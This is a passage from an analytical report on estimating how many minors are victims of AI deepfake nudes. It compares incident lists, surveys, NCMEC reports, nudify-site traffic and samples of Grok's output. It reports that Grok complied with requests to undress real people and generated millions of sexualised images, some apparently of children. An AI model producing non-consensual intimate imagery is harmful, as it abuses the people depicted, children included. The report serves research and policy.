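| Encode, 2025 | News reports and anonymous victims | An incident | Fewer than 20 known from the news | Anonymous reports can't be checked |
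| Indicator and WIRED, April 2026 | News reports | A school case involving a nudify tool | 88 | The map links to its sources |
| Cybernews, to September 2026 | A database of published incidents | Any deepfake incident in education | 83, about 59 of them sexual | Staff checked entries and removed duplicates |

Cybernews counted 41 incidents in 2025 and 42 by 16 September 2026. At that pace the 2026 total would be about 59, a rise of more than 40%. Incidents may have become that much more common, or journalists may have become more interested in them, and a list made from news reports isn't enough to tell which.

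### Which cases get on to a list

Few cases reach these lists. Japan's police recorded 114 cases in 2025, including 65 in which the person responsible went to the victim's school. Korean schools reported 504 in less than nine months of 2024. The Indicator map has 88 cases from 28 countries over a longer period. The definitions differ somewhat, and Korea was in the middle of a panic, but the map clearly contains only a small part of the cases that schools and police in these two countries knew about.

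Coverage is also uneven between countries. Of the incidents in the Cybernews count with a known location, 49, or 68%, happened in the United States. Cybernews warns that this may reflect differences in press coverage, reporting rules and access to public data, so the figure can't show that American schools have more cases. A list compiled mostly from English-language sources will miss a case that only a local paper in Brazil or Pakistan covered, even though UNICEF's surveys suggest both countries have many victims.

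Journalists may not hear about a case if the school persuades families to keep quiet. NCMEC's *The Deepfake Dilemma* (2025) describes a high school in Iowa where classmates had made fake nudes of 44 girls. According to the victims, the school official who told their parents also warned them not to talk about it. The girls were angry about the warning, and the case became public.

A case with 44 victims is also more likely to make the news than a case with one, because 44 families might call a reporter. This makes it risky to calculate victims per case from press reports. Dividing 640 children by 88 instances gives about seven each, but many of the articles don't say how many children were affected. If only half of the instances had a count, the average for those would be more than 14. Two cases the size of the Iowa one would account for about a seventh of all the children on the map. Multiplying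 any of these averages by an estimate of all school cases would probably overstate the number of victims, since small cases seldom get reported.

The lists are also skewed toward certain kinds of offender and victim. Teachers and other staff made the deepfakes in 18% of the incidents Cybernews counted, whereas adults the child knew were responsible for about 6% of cases in Japan's police figures. Cybernews included non-sexual deepfakes and universities, which may explain part of the difference. The lists probably overrepresent adults too, because their arrests are public and most courts keep the names and cases of 14-year-olds private. Where Cybernews could determine the victim's sex, 97% were female. Some of the male victims in Thorn's surveys may be boys whom strangers blackmailed, and they are unlikely to appear in stories about schools.

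Duplicates and bundled cases can distort lists, especially automated ones. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to help turn news coverage into incident entries. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Target School Communities in Australia* (2026) is a single entry that covers more than 100 cases eSafety had reported, some of which were memes or other non-sexual material. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Nudes of Children Prompt Parental Caution Online* (2025) would carry the same weight in a count of entries, but it describes a general trend of parents no longer posting photos of their children.

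### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

Two incomplete lists can sometimes be used to estimate how many cases are on neither. Biologists do this with animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake. The method is called capture-recapture, and with lists of incidents the formula is:

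N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

N is the estimated total, n1 and n2 are the numbers of entries on the two lists, and m is the number that appear on both. The formula adds 1s because it would otherwise tend to overestimate the total when the numbers are small.

Suppose one list has 88 entries, like the Indicator map, and an invented second list has 60, including 30 that are also on the first. The formula gives 89 × 61 ÷ 31 − 1, or about 174 incidents in total. The two lists together contain 118 different incidents, so about 56 would be on neither. Because of chance alone, the true total could be anywhere from about 140 to 208.

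The formula works only if being on one list doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other. Lists that draw on the same press coverage break this rule, because a case on national television will be on both. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. If 45 of the 60 entries were shared instead of 30, the estimate would fall to 117. Cases that the press never covers can't get on either list, so at best the method would estimate how many incidents journalists have reported.

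Other errors push the estimate up. If one list gives a school's name and the other only its town, a researcher may fail to match them. Finding only 20 of the 30 matches in the example would raise the estimate from 174 to about 258. False entries also raise the estimate because they can't match anything. If 15 of the 60 entries on the second list were false, removing them would lower the estimate to about 131.

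Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for deepfake nudes in schools. A researcher could compare the Indicator and Cybernews lists for sexual incidents at schools since January 2025, but both lists come from published reports, so the estimate would be too low. Encode's anonymous reports would meet the method's need for a source outside the press, but victims give few details, so it would be hard to match a report to a news story.

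### What a list can establish

The Korean volunteers' main contribution was to prove that the abuse was happening, which takes only one documented case. Before Ko's article, few people knew that offenders had organised chat rooms by school.

Detailed lists also show how cases tend to unfold. He and Billen found that American cases typically begin with an advertisement for a nudify tool on social media, and that the victim often finds out only after the image spreads. They also found mistakes by schools, including one in New Jersey that announced victims' names over the intercom. Indicator noticed that many of the boys seemed not to understand the harm they had caused. These findings can help a head teacher write a procedure even though nobody knows how common the cases are, but cases that were handled quietly may have gone differently.

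A list can also set a minimum. Indicator's 88 instances and 640 children are a minimum for school cases worldwide, though a very low one compared with UNICEF's February 2026 figure of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries. A minimum can include only real cases, so the much larger Korean total of 500 schools can't serve as one.

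## Data from platforms and AI companies

Companies whose services people use to make and share deepfake nudes have evidence that schools, police and reporters don't. They can see what users upload and request, and what the software produces. Outsiders can see some of this when a chatbot posts its images publicly or an analytics firm estimates a website's traffic. These figures count activity on a service, such as files, requests, visits or views, and it is hard to estimate from them how many children are involved.

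### What AI companies publish

OpenAI and Anthropic publish half-yearly figures on their reports to NCMEC's tipline. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, 69% more than in the first half of 2025. The 2024 figures in the table come from a WIRED article that Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025) summarises.

| Company and period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content |
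|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | – | 613 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | – | 5,005 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 15,079 | – |

Between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, the number of reports from OpenAI rose 79-fold, but the number of pieces of content in them rose only 23-fold, so the average fell from 3.4 pieces per report to one. OpenAI may have started filing a separate report for each file, which alone would have more than tripled the number of reports. OpenAI warns that it may report the same user or file several times, and that it sends supplemental reports about the worst cases.

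OpenAI does not separate AI-generated images from other material in either of its totals, and both include uploads as well as requests. Google publishes the number of reports it makes to NCMEC, but not the share that involve AI.

OpenAI's filing practices may have had a large effect on the national figures. NCMEC received about 105,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, excluding Amazon's. If OpenAI marked all 75,027 of its reports from that period as AI-related, they made up about 70% of that total.

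Anthropic (2026) sorts its reports by how it found the material. Of the 15,079 reports from the first half of 2026, 12,614 (84%) came from matching uploads against the hashes of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier, a model trained to recognise abuse images that aren't in any database, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar offences. These three figures add up to 254 fewer than the total. A new fake of a classmate can't match a known hash, so it could appear only among the classifier's finds, mixed in with new photographs of real abuse.

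The growth in Anthropic's figures is hard to interpret because the company changed its unit. It counted 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second, but for 2026 it published the number of reports instead. The amount of content tripled in six months if each report contained one piece, or rose tenfold if reports averaged 3.4 pieces, as OpenAI's did in early 2024.

Anthropic's account bans rose even faster than its child-safety figures, from 1.45 million to 11.4 million in six months, but the bans cover every kind of violation. Users appealed about the same share of bans in both periods. Anthropic reversed about 3% of the appealed bans in the first period and 11% in the second, so a larger share of the later bans were probably mistakes.

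Any of these numbers may rise only because a company has become better at finding material. Suppose users upload 20,000 illegal files in each of two half-years. A company that catches 5% of them in the first period reports 1,000. If it then installs a classifier and catches 50% in the second, it reports 10,000, although the number of illegal uploads hasn't changed. To distinguish better detection from an increase in illegal uploads, a reader would need to know how many uploads the company scanned and what share of illegal files its tools miss. Neither company's figures include this.

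Low numbers of reports are just as ambiguous, because American law doesn't require companies to look for CSAM. A company that doesn't scan for it could report very little and look better than one that scans everything.

### Estimating from a sample of Grok's images

Outsiders could count the images made by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because it posts them publicly on X. From late December 2025, many users asked it to undress people in other people's photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 4.4 million Grok images in nine days, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before.

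The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted over about 11 days from 29 December. It classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. CCDH then scaled these counts up to all the images, with each sampled image representing about 231. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the resulting estimates as 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that likely showed children.

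When the sample is scaled up, chance could move the estimate of three million images by about 1% either way, but the estimate for children by about 20%. By Wilson's method, the range for images of children is roughly 19,000 to 28,000, so only the first digit or two of "23,338" are reliable. Figures for smaller groups are less certain still. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January, but that is only about 29 images, and the true share could be from 21% to 38%.

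### Judging age and consent

Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) describes how CCDH judged age. An OpenAI model assessed whether each image was photorealistic, whether it was sexualised and how old the person looked. People then checked every image the model had classed as showing a child to confirm that the subject was clearly a minor. This would have removed adults mistaken for children, but it wouldn't have recovered children mistaken for adults, and many 16-year-olds could pass for 20. The count of images of minors is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

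The model scored 95% on F1, which combines the share of its flags that were correct with the share of true cases it found. It isn't clear which of the three judgements the score describes. A good score for sexualised images, which made up two-thirds of the sample, would be weak evidence of how well the model recognised the one image in 200 that showed a child. A CCDH spokesperson quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* called the whole sample "manually reviewed", but Red Hot Cyber mentions manual checks only for the images of children.

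CCDH's definition of a sexualized image also covers much more than deepfake nudes. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it included photorealistic images of people in underwear, in swimwear or in sexual poses. CCDH didn't examine the prompts, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from images Grok generated from a description. An AFP story in SpaceDaily notes that CCDH did not say how many of the images were made without the consent of the people in them. But OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry, describes all three million as non-consensual.

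X and xAI did not reply when the New York Times asked for comment on the estimates, and the newspaper quotes no figures from X. X had restricted image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January. The week before the estimates came out, it announced that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing, and said it had "zero tolerance for any forms of child sexual exploitation".

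### Other estimates of Grok's output

A second sample gives a lower share of images showing minors. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 Grok images for AI Forensics, a research group that investigates online platforms. Google's Gemini model classified about 400 of them (2%) as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the sample. At that rate, the 4.6 million images in CCDH's estimate would include about 7,000 such images instead of 23,000.

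Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, so the choice of period and definition matters more. Bouchaud's sample ended on 1 January, a day after the surge began, and Bouchaud counted clothing but not poses, while CCDH counted both.

| Estimate | Sample | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000 images | 11 days from 29 December 2025 | Photorealistic people in sexual poses or situations, or in underwear, swimwear or similar | 65% (appearing to be children: 0.5%) |
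| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images | 1–7 January 2026 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images | 25 December 2025 – 1 January 2026 | People in minimal clothing | 53% (girls or young women, after a check by hand: 0.15%) |
| *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* | 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image | 19 February – 27 March 2026 | A user asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied | About 3% |

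None of these shares can be converted into a number of victims. In most of the examples Bouchaud found, teenagers had posted photographs of themselves with a harmless request to Grok, and other users then asked for altered versions. Several of those requests were replies to one teenager's post, so the 30 images may show far fewer than 30 girls. Other images may not show real people.

Reports of these figures also contain unit errors. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) gives the researcher Genevieve Oh's estimate as about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, while Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* gives 6,700 a day. The hourly figure is far more plausible, because CCDH's total is equivalent to about 11,400 an hour.

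The restrictions on X clearly reduced the share of images showing people in minimal clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that it had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. The 3% in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* isn't evidence of a further fall, because that study used a much narrower definition.

The 3% could be too low. An AI model flagged 2,643 of the 50,041 conversations, and a researcher confirmed 1,526 of them. In a test on 200 conversations, the model found about 98% of the true cases, which suggests that it missed roughly one among the 100 it had cleared. The same error rate among the 47,398 conversations it cleared in the full study would add about 470 cases and raise the share to 4%. The researchers also had to leave out 1,436 conversations whose pictures had disappeared from X. Counting all of those as cases would raise the original 3%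 to nearly 6%. Users and moderators have more reason to delete an abusive picture than an ordinary one, so the missing conversations probably included a higher share of cases than the rest.

The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of the cases. The study used a model to classify the people depicted by apparent gender and public role, but not by age. The model labeled 23% of them private individuals, but that share is doubtful because it identified roles correctly only 52% of the time when the researchers checked. The study can't show how many were classmates of the person making the request.

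### Nudify sites, traffic and advertising

Another approach is to measure the supply of nudify tools. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that works on extremism and online harm, found 181 nudify websites. Together they had over 40 million unique visitors a month, and the largest had 9 million. At least 163 appeared to be accessible from the UK.

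Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) counted more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. This figure and ISD's don't show that traffic quadrupled in under a year, because ISD covered 181 sites and counted unique visitors rather than visits. A person who returns to a site five times adds five visits but only one unique visitor. ISD's count can also include the same person several times if it added up the sites' totals and the person used more than one site.

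Combined traffic to all sites is a better guide to demand than traffic to a single site. Indicator found that one well-known site's main address had more than twice as many visits in October 2025 as in an average month between December 2024 and May 2025. Traffic to the group of ten sites grew by only 4%, so some of that site's new visitors may have moved from its competitors. Operators also change addresses when somebody blocks them, so an analyst who tracks only the old address will record a collapse in traffic even if visitors have moved to the new one.

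Traffic data show that many people are interested in these tools, but not how old the visitors are, whose photographs they upload, or whether they upload anything. In a made-up example, if 5% of 10 million monthly visits produced an image and 5% of those images showed minors, the sites would make 25,000 images of minors a month. If the shares were 50% and 20%, they would make a million. The traffic data give no reason to prefer either total, and both would include repeated images of the same child.

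Purchase records would be better evidence. *Don't Look at This Photograph*, by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, describes sites that sell packages of credits for making images. These sites and their payment companies could therefore count paying customers, though they might not know customers' real ages. Outsiders see marketing claims instead. One service claims that its affiliates, who earn a commission for sending it customers, have made $2.6 million, but Graphika could not verify this.

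Advertising figures measure how hard sellers are trying to reach people. Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudify tools on Meta's platforms in 2025, including at least 9,156 for 11 tools since 10 September. These figures don't show how many people saw each advertisement, and they are minimums because Indicator could count only the advertisements it found. Indicator also reported that many of the tools have apps in Apple's and Google's stores, which matters for estimating use because a person who installs an app may never visit the website again.

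Gibson and colleagues audited 20 of the sites and found that many target women and that their features go beyond removing clothes. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the forum 4chan, points out that audits of this kind don't observe the images people make and exchange. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps the parts of the supply beyond websites, including AI models, the platforms that host them, app stores, search engines, online communities and payment companies. If a site closed and its users moved to a chatbot or a downloaded model, the number of sites would fall even though those users hadn't stopped.

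### Two measures of Instagram

A platform can also measure how often its users see harmful content, and the result depends heavily on whether it counts views or surveys users. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes the share of content views that involve rule-breaking material. It estimated that bullying and harassment accounted for five or six of every 10,000 content views on Instagram from July to September 2021.

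At about the same time, Instagram ran its Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) survey of users, from 27 June to 8 July 2021. The survey became public through lawsuits against Meta, and Instagram (2024) describes the method in slides that became a court exhibit. A random sample of users answered questions about five problems chosen at random from a list of 22, and could say that each had happened in the last seven days, earlier, or never. Among users aged 22 to 26, 31.1% said they had seen someone bully another person on Instagram in the past week. Among those aged 13 to 15, 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls said they had been the target.

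These results sound as if they describe different platforms, but both can be right. If five views in 10,000 are of bullying, a person who sees 500 posts a week has this chance of seeing at least one case:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^500 = 22%

If 99.95% of views are free of bullying and bullying posts are spread evenly, 39% of users who view 1,000 posts a week would see at least one bullying post that week. The number of posts is invented. A company can therefore report the 99.95% figure while a fifth or more of its users see bullying every week.

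Meta's figure also includes only content that breaks its rules, while BEEF covered anything users recognised as insults, exclusion or threats, whether or not it broke a rule. Of the users who had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, 68.6% said this had happened in direct messages, which a measure of views on public posts would miss. Among respondents aged 13 to 15, 13% reported an unwanted sexual advance in the past week.

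Meta disputes what the survey can show. According to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026), Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a deposition that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic". A Meta spokesman said the 19% figure for unwanted nude images came from what users reported about their experiences, not from a review of posts. afridaynews' *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that Meta said the survey had not defined unwanted advances precisely. It adds that the first results were higher and that Instagram revised them down.

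Some of this criticism is fair. "Unwanted sexual advances" could mean anything from a clumsy compliment to a threat, and Instagram knew the ages of only the 67.5% of respondents who finished the survey. But a random sample of a platform's own users avoids the recruitment problems of opt-in panels, and people can remember the past week more easily than a whole childhood. Instagram also planned to link the answers to logs of what each respondent had viewed, which no outside pollster can do. Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*, an interview with Arturo Béjar, who worked on the survey, puts the number of responses at 270,000.

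Neither measure gives a figure for deepfake nudes, and both would be poorly suited to counting them. Suppose that in one week a platform's users post fakes of 1,000 girls, 200 classmates see each one, and the platform has 10 billion views of all content. The fakes would account for one view in 50,000. A measure based on views would also give a video watched by a million strangers 5,000 times the weight of a fake seen by 200 classmates, even if the fake ruins a girl's year at school.

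A survey like BEEF would have the opposite problem and overcount victims. If 2% of teenagers become victims each year, with cases spread evenly over the year, about 0.04% become victims in any one week. A platform that asked 60,000 teenagers about the past seven days would find about 24 victims, and even a 0.1% false-positive rate would add about 60 people who were not victims.

### Where nobody is counting

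The Grok estimates cover only images that Grok posted on X. The restrictions did not extend to its separate app and website, where AI Forensics and WIRED found that users could generate far more explicit images. IWF's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) describes illegal images of girls aged 11 to 13 that people on a dark-web forum said they had made with Grok. A sample of public posts would not have included any of these images. Grok may look worse than other chatbots partly because its images on X were public, whereas most chatbots show images only to the user who asked for them.

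If a boy sends a sexual deepfake to his friends in an end-to-end encrypted chat, the company that runs the chat can't see the image or count it unless someone in the group reports it. Tools on users' phones that check for known images before they are sent would miss a new fake. The case may still show up in a survey or be reported to a school.

No company has a record of an image that someone makes with a model on their own computer. The site that hosts the model may have a count of downloads, but a person who downloads it may make no sexual images or thousands, and people can copy the file without downloading it again. If offenders move from commercial services to their own machines, companies will report fewer cases while the abuse continues.

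Small services leave a different gap, because they could count abuse cases but mostly have no reason to publish the numbers. Only about 300 companies sent any reports to NCMEC in 2025. A nudify site that reported its customers would also be reporting itself, and many of these sites operate across borders, where a regulator has little power to demand records.

Outside researchers also meet resistance. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh, the head of technology research at AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated systems, writes that X blocked the group's research into sexual deepfakes on the platform. He says these deepfakes go well beyond Grok. Lakatos's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, an investigation of the nudifier industry's finances, led to a threat of legal action against Indicator in the United Arab Emirates. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its collection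 of data on hate speech from X and appealed after a court dismissed the case.

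## Can the figures be reconciled?

A news database yields 640 child victims worldwide, UNICEF estimates more than a million in nine countries in one year, and one survey counts a third of American teenagers as victims. Many of these figures can be true at once because they count different things. The table lists the main figures, and its last column gives each one's likely error as an estimate of the number or share of minors who have had a deepfake nude made of them.

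| Source | Unit | Period | Population | Figure | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn, 2024 | Teenagers who know of a deepfake nude of themselves | Ever | US, ages 13–17 | 6% | Could be either way |
| Thorn, 2025 | Same | Ever | US, ages 13–17 | 4% | Could be either way |
| Common Sense Media | Teenagers who have seen AI sexual content of themselves | Ever | US, ages 13–17 | About 5% | Too high on consent, too low on unseen images |
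| Steel | Teenagers who report a non-consensual AI nude | Ever | US, English-speaking, ages 13–17 | 36.3% | Too high |
| UNICEF | Children who report a sexual AI fake | Past year | Internet users aged 12–17, nine countries | 1.9% (1.1 million) | Could be either way |
| Laird and colleagues | Students who have heard of a case | 2024–25 school year | US, grades 9–12 | 12% | Far too high |
| NCMEC | Reports of users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 2025 | Worldwide | Over 7,000 | Far too low |
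| Korean Education Ministry | Victims whom schools reported | January to 27 September 2024 | Korean schools, including staff | 833 | Too low |
| Japanese police | Cases | 2025 | Japan, mostly school pupils | 114 | Too low |
| Indicator | Children in press reports | To April 2026 | 28 countries | Over 640 | Far too low |

Only the two Thorn surveys share a unit, a period and a population. The other rows can still be checked against one another because some figures set a minimum or maximum for others.

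### American teenagers and the tipline

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Annual Estimates of the Resident Population by Single Year of Age* (2025) put the number of 13- to 17-year-olds at 21,894,033 on 1 July 2024. The next table applies the survey results to that number and compares them with NCMEC's 7,000 reports, which come from all over the world. About 9% of all CyberTipline reports in 2025 concerned users in the United States. If the same share applied to the 7,000, roughly 630 would concern U.S. users.

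| Share ever depicted | Teenagers | 7,000 reports as a share | 630 reports as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.09 million | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 6% | 1.31 million | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 36% | 7.88 million | 0.09% | 0.008% |

The surveys cover a lifetime, while the reports cover one year. If the 5% became victims at an even rate over three years, each in only one of those years, there would be about 365,000 victims a year, and the 630 reports would be equal to 0.17% of that number.

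Such a tiny reporting fraction is credible, but it would also be credible if the 36% figure were right. Companies seldom see pupils nudifying classmates' photos, so the tipline would receive few of these cases whether there were 300,000 a year or three million. Its figures therefore can't show which survey is right.

A stricter test is to compare how many victims say they went to the police with how many reports police receive. In Thorn's first survey, 21% of victims said they had gone to the police. If 6% of American teenagers are victims, that makes about 276,000 who went to the police, or 138,000 a year over two years. Korean police received 1,827 reports about victims of all ages in the year to October 2025. The United States has between six and seven times Korea's population, so the Korean rate would give about 12,000 reports a year, less than a tenth of the number implied by the survey.

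American police may hold many cases that nobody has counted. But the 21% comes from only 17 people, some of them aged 18 to 20, and anyone who wrongly said yes to being a victim might also have said yes to calling the police. I trust the 6% more than the 21%. With Steel's 36%, the same calculation gives almost 1.7 million teenagers who had been to the police, which is not believable.

### Steel against the other American surveys

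The school polls set a rough maximum for the rates in the victim surveys. Laird and colleagues asked students whether they had heard of deepfakes of someone associated with their school being shared. A girl who knows that someone has shared a fake nude of her should say yes, so the share of students who have heard of a case should be at least as large as the share who know that someone shared a fake of them that year.

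Thorn's and Common Sense Media's results pass this test easily, because their lifetime figures of 4% to 6% are well below the 12% to 15% of high-school students who had heard of a case in a single school year. Steel's result fails it, because 33.2% of teenagers in his survey said someone had shared a non-consensual image of them. The polls found that 15% of high-school students had heard of a case in 2023–24 and 12% in 2024–25, which adds up to only 27% even if no student heard of a case in both years. To fit Steel's result, nearly one in five victims would have had to answer no in the polls, and no friend or classmate of any victim could have heard of a case.

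The test isn't exact, because Steel included 13-year-olds, some of the sharing may have happened before 2023 or away from school, and the school polls may be too low. These differences could explain a gap of a few percentage points, but victims' friends would surely have raised the poll results far above 27%.

The figures for receiving images conflict in the same way. In Steel's survey, 54.4% of teenagers had received at least one image made with a nudification tool. Ten months later, only 44% of teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey had seen *any* sexual content they believed to be AI-generated, including cartoon characters and celebrities. In Thorn's 2025 survey, 7% had seen a deepfake nude of another minor and 13% weren't sure. Steel also cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, in which 27.4% of young people had received sexual images of any kind, about half his figure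 for nudified images alone.

The other surveys agree reasonably well on this point. About 8% of all the teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey had seen AI sexual content of a friend, peer or other person they knew, close to Thorn's 7%. Burson ran both surveys, but the questions were different, so the results could easily have diverged.

Steel's result therefore still conflicts with the others after allowing for differences in units and periods, and his figure is much more likely to be wrong. Save the Children Spain's result doesn't fit either. One in five Spaniards aged 18 to 21 said they had been depicted in a deepfake nude while they were minors, while 8% of Americans aged 18 to 20 in Thorn's first survey reported being depicted in one at any age. The Spanish question was narrower, but the result was two and a half times as high.

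### A million children and 640

Thorn's and UNICEF's figures could be compatible, although they look far apart. If 5% of American teenagers became victims over about three years, each in only one of those years, the yearly rate would be about 1.7%. UNICEF's yearly rate across nine countries is 1.9%, with national rates from 0.4% to 4.3%. The closeness is partly luck, because the countries differ and counting teenagers who were victims in more than one year would raise the American rate.

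UNICEF's figure of 1.1 million children is about 1,700 times the 640 in Indicator's database. Underreporting and limited press coverage could together explain the gap. Children in UNICEF's surveys reported fewer than 1% of cases of other technology-facilitated abuse to an official body. If the same held for AI fakes, at most about 11,000 of the 1.1 million cases would have been reported to one. Journalists would then have needed to cover about 6% of those for the count to reach 640.

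That 6% isn't an estimate of press coverage, because the two sources mostly cover different places. Indicator relied mainly on the English-language press, while Brazil, Pakistan and Mexico account for 86% of UNICEF's total.

The small number on the list is no reason to doubt UNICEF's total, but it doesn't support the total either. An incident list is compatible with almost any number of victims above the number it records. If UNICEF's estimate were ten times too high, the real number would be 110,000, and the list would still be missing more than 99% of victims.

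### Rising counts and falling polls

Trends are harder to reconcile than levels. Most counts of reports and images have risen steeply, but both of the American surveys that have been repeated show declines.

| Series | Change | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| NCMEC's AI-related reports, leaving out Amazon's 1.1 million in 2025 | 67,000 in 2024 to over 400,000 in 2025 (1.5 million with Amazon's) | Possibly more scanning by AI companies, and more use of the AI label |
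| IWF's AI-generated videos | 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025 | Video software became realistic |
| IWF's AI-generated still images | About 7,030 in 2024, 4,586 in 2025, 6,310 in the first half of 2026 | AI images became harder to recognise |
| Korean police reports | 1.9 a day before the 2024 crackdown, 5.0 a day in the year to October 2025 | Publicity, and a new offence of possession |
| Japanese police cases | 114 in 2025, 123 in the first half of 2026 | Possibly publicity |
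| Report Remove cases with a suspected fake | 397 in 2025, 420 in the first half of 2026 | The "faked" option was new in 2025 |
| Students who had heard of a deepfake nude at school | 15% in 2023–24 to 12% in 2024–25 | Possibly a different mix of respondents |
| Teenagers with a deepfake nude made of them | 6% in 2024 to 4% in 2025 | A longer definition, and possibly different panels |

Both trends could be right. A single offender with better software can make hundreds of images of a child where he once made ten, so the IWF's count would rise sharply while a survey still recorded one victim. The IWF and the surveys also cover different children. The children in the IWF's images are most often aged 7 to 10, and none of the American surveys asked children of that age about deepfake nudes of themselves. Adults could be making far more material while the share of teenagers targeted by classmates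 stays the same.

The evidence that the share stayed the same, let alone fell, is weak. In Thorn's 2025 survey, the share of teenagers who had ever had a sexual interaction online fell by six percentage points to 34%. The share who had ever been asked for a nude by someone online fell by five points to 21%, and the share who had ever sent a nude of themselves fell by four points to 11%. Like the fall in resharing other people's nudes, these drops in lifetime experience suggest that the mix of respondents had changed.

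Thorn says its methods have been consistent since 2019, apart from minor adjustments to sampling partners, quotas and the platforms it asks about. It also says it checks for bots, including with software that detects disguised locations and a daily manual review of written answers. If these checks were stricter than the year before, they could account for some of the drop.

In the school polls, the share of students who knew of any deepfake connected with their school also fell, from the 40% that Langreo reported to 36% a year later, according to K-12 Dive. The three-point fall for deepfake nudes was therefore part of a general decline in the share of students who said they had heard of deepfakes at their school.

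The best evidence of a real increase comes from the first half of 2026. Japanese police and Report Remove each recorded more cases in those six months than in all of 2025, and the IWF recorded still images at almost three times the previous year's rate. These bodies learn of cases in different ways, so a change in one organisation's form or software can't explain all three increases. But publicity about Grok's images in January could have prompted more reports in both Britain and Japan, and Grok may also have added to the abuse itself.

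The youth surveys ended too early to settle this. Thorn's latest fieldwork finished on 1 December 2025 and Common Sense Media's on 9 December, a few weeks before large numbers of users began asking Grok to undress people. UNICEF has surveyed each country only once, and no published series has asked the same population more than once, in the same words, whether they became a victim in the past year. Survey data therefore can't show whether more minors became victims in 2025 than in 2024, or how much worse 2026 has been.

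### What reviews conclude

No published meta-analysis appears to pool estimates of how common deepfake nudes of minors are, and reviews of related subjects explain why one would be difficult. *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a scoping review (a survey of what research exists on a subject), concludes that there is little research on prevalence. Many studies group deepfakes with leaked real images or ordinary photo editing, so their results can't be separated by type. The review also cites an earlier review of image-based sexual abuse that found no figures for how many people create deepfakes.

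*Measuring Technology-Facilitated Sexual Violence and Abuse* examined 218 studies and found that 30 measured image-based sexual abuse. Only five of the 30 targeted adolescents. Researchers had validated the measures in six of the 30, meaning they had tested whether the questions capture what they are supposed to. One of those six studies measured belief in myths about this abuse, not how many people had experienced it.

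The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of AI risks, cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said someone had generated non-consensual intimate images of them. Its examples of abuse among children are schools' accounts of nudify apps and a study of 17 American educators. It describes the victims as overwhelmingly women and girls, and its chart on this point uses the OECD's monitor, which draws on news coverage. However, the surveys of American teenagers show slightly more boys than girls among victims, and this conflict is only partly resolved.

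Thorn warns that studies of technology-facilitated abuse are inherently hard to compare because their samples, definitions, dates and methods differ. Research on sexting had a similar problem. Steel cites an early American estimate that 2.5% of young people had made or appeared in sexual images of themselves, while the later meta-analysis put the share who had made them at 14.8%. That gap is about sixfold, like the one between Steel and Thorn, but unlike that one it partly reflects real growth between the studies.

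## What a reliable measurement programme would need

To find out how many minors become victims each year, and whether the number is rising, a country would have to ask a large random sample of young people the same questions every year. No country appears to do this for deepfake nudes. ONS, Britain's official statistics office, has done much of the groundwork by spending several years testing whether it can survey children about abuse of all kinds.

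### One set of questions

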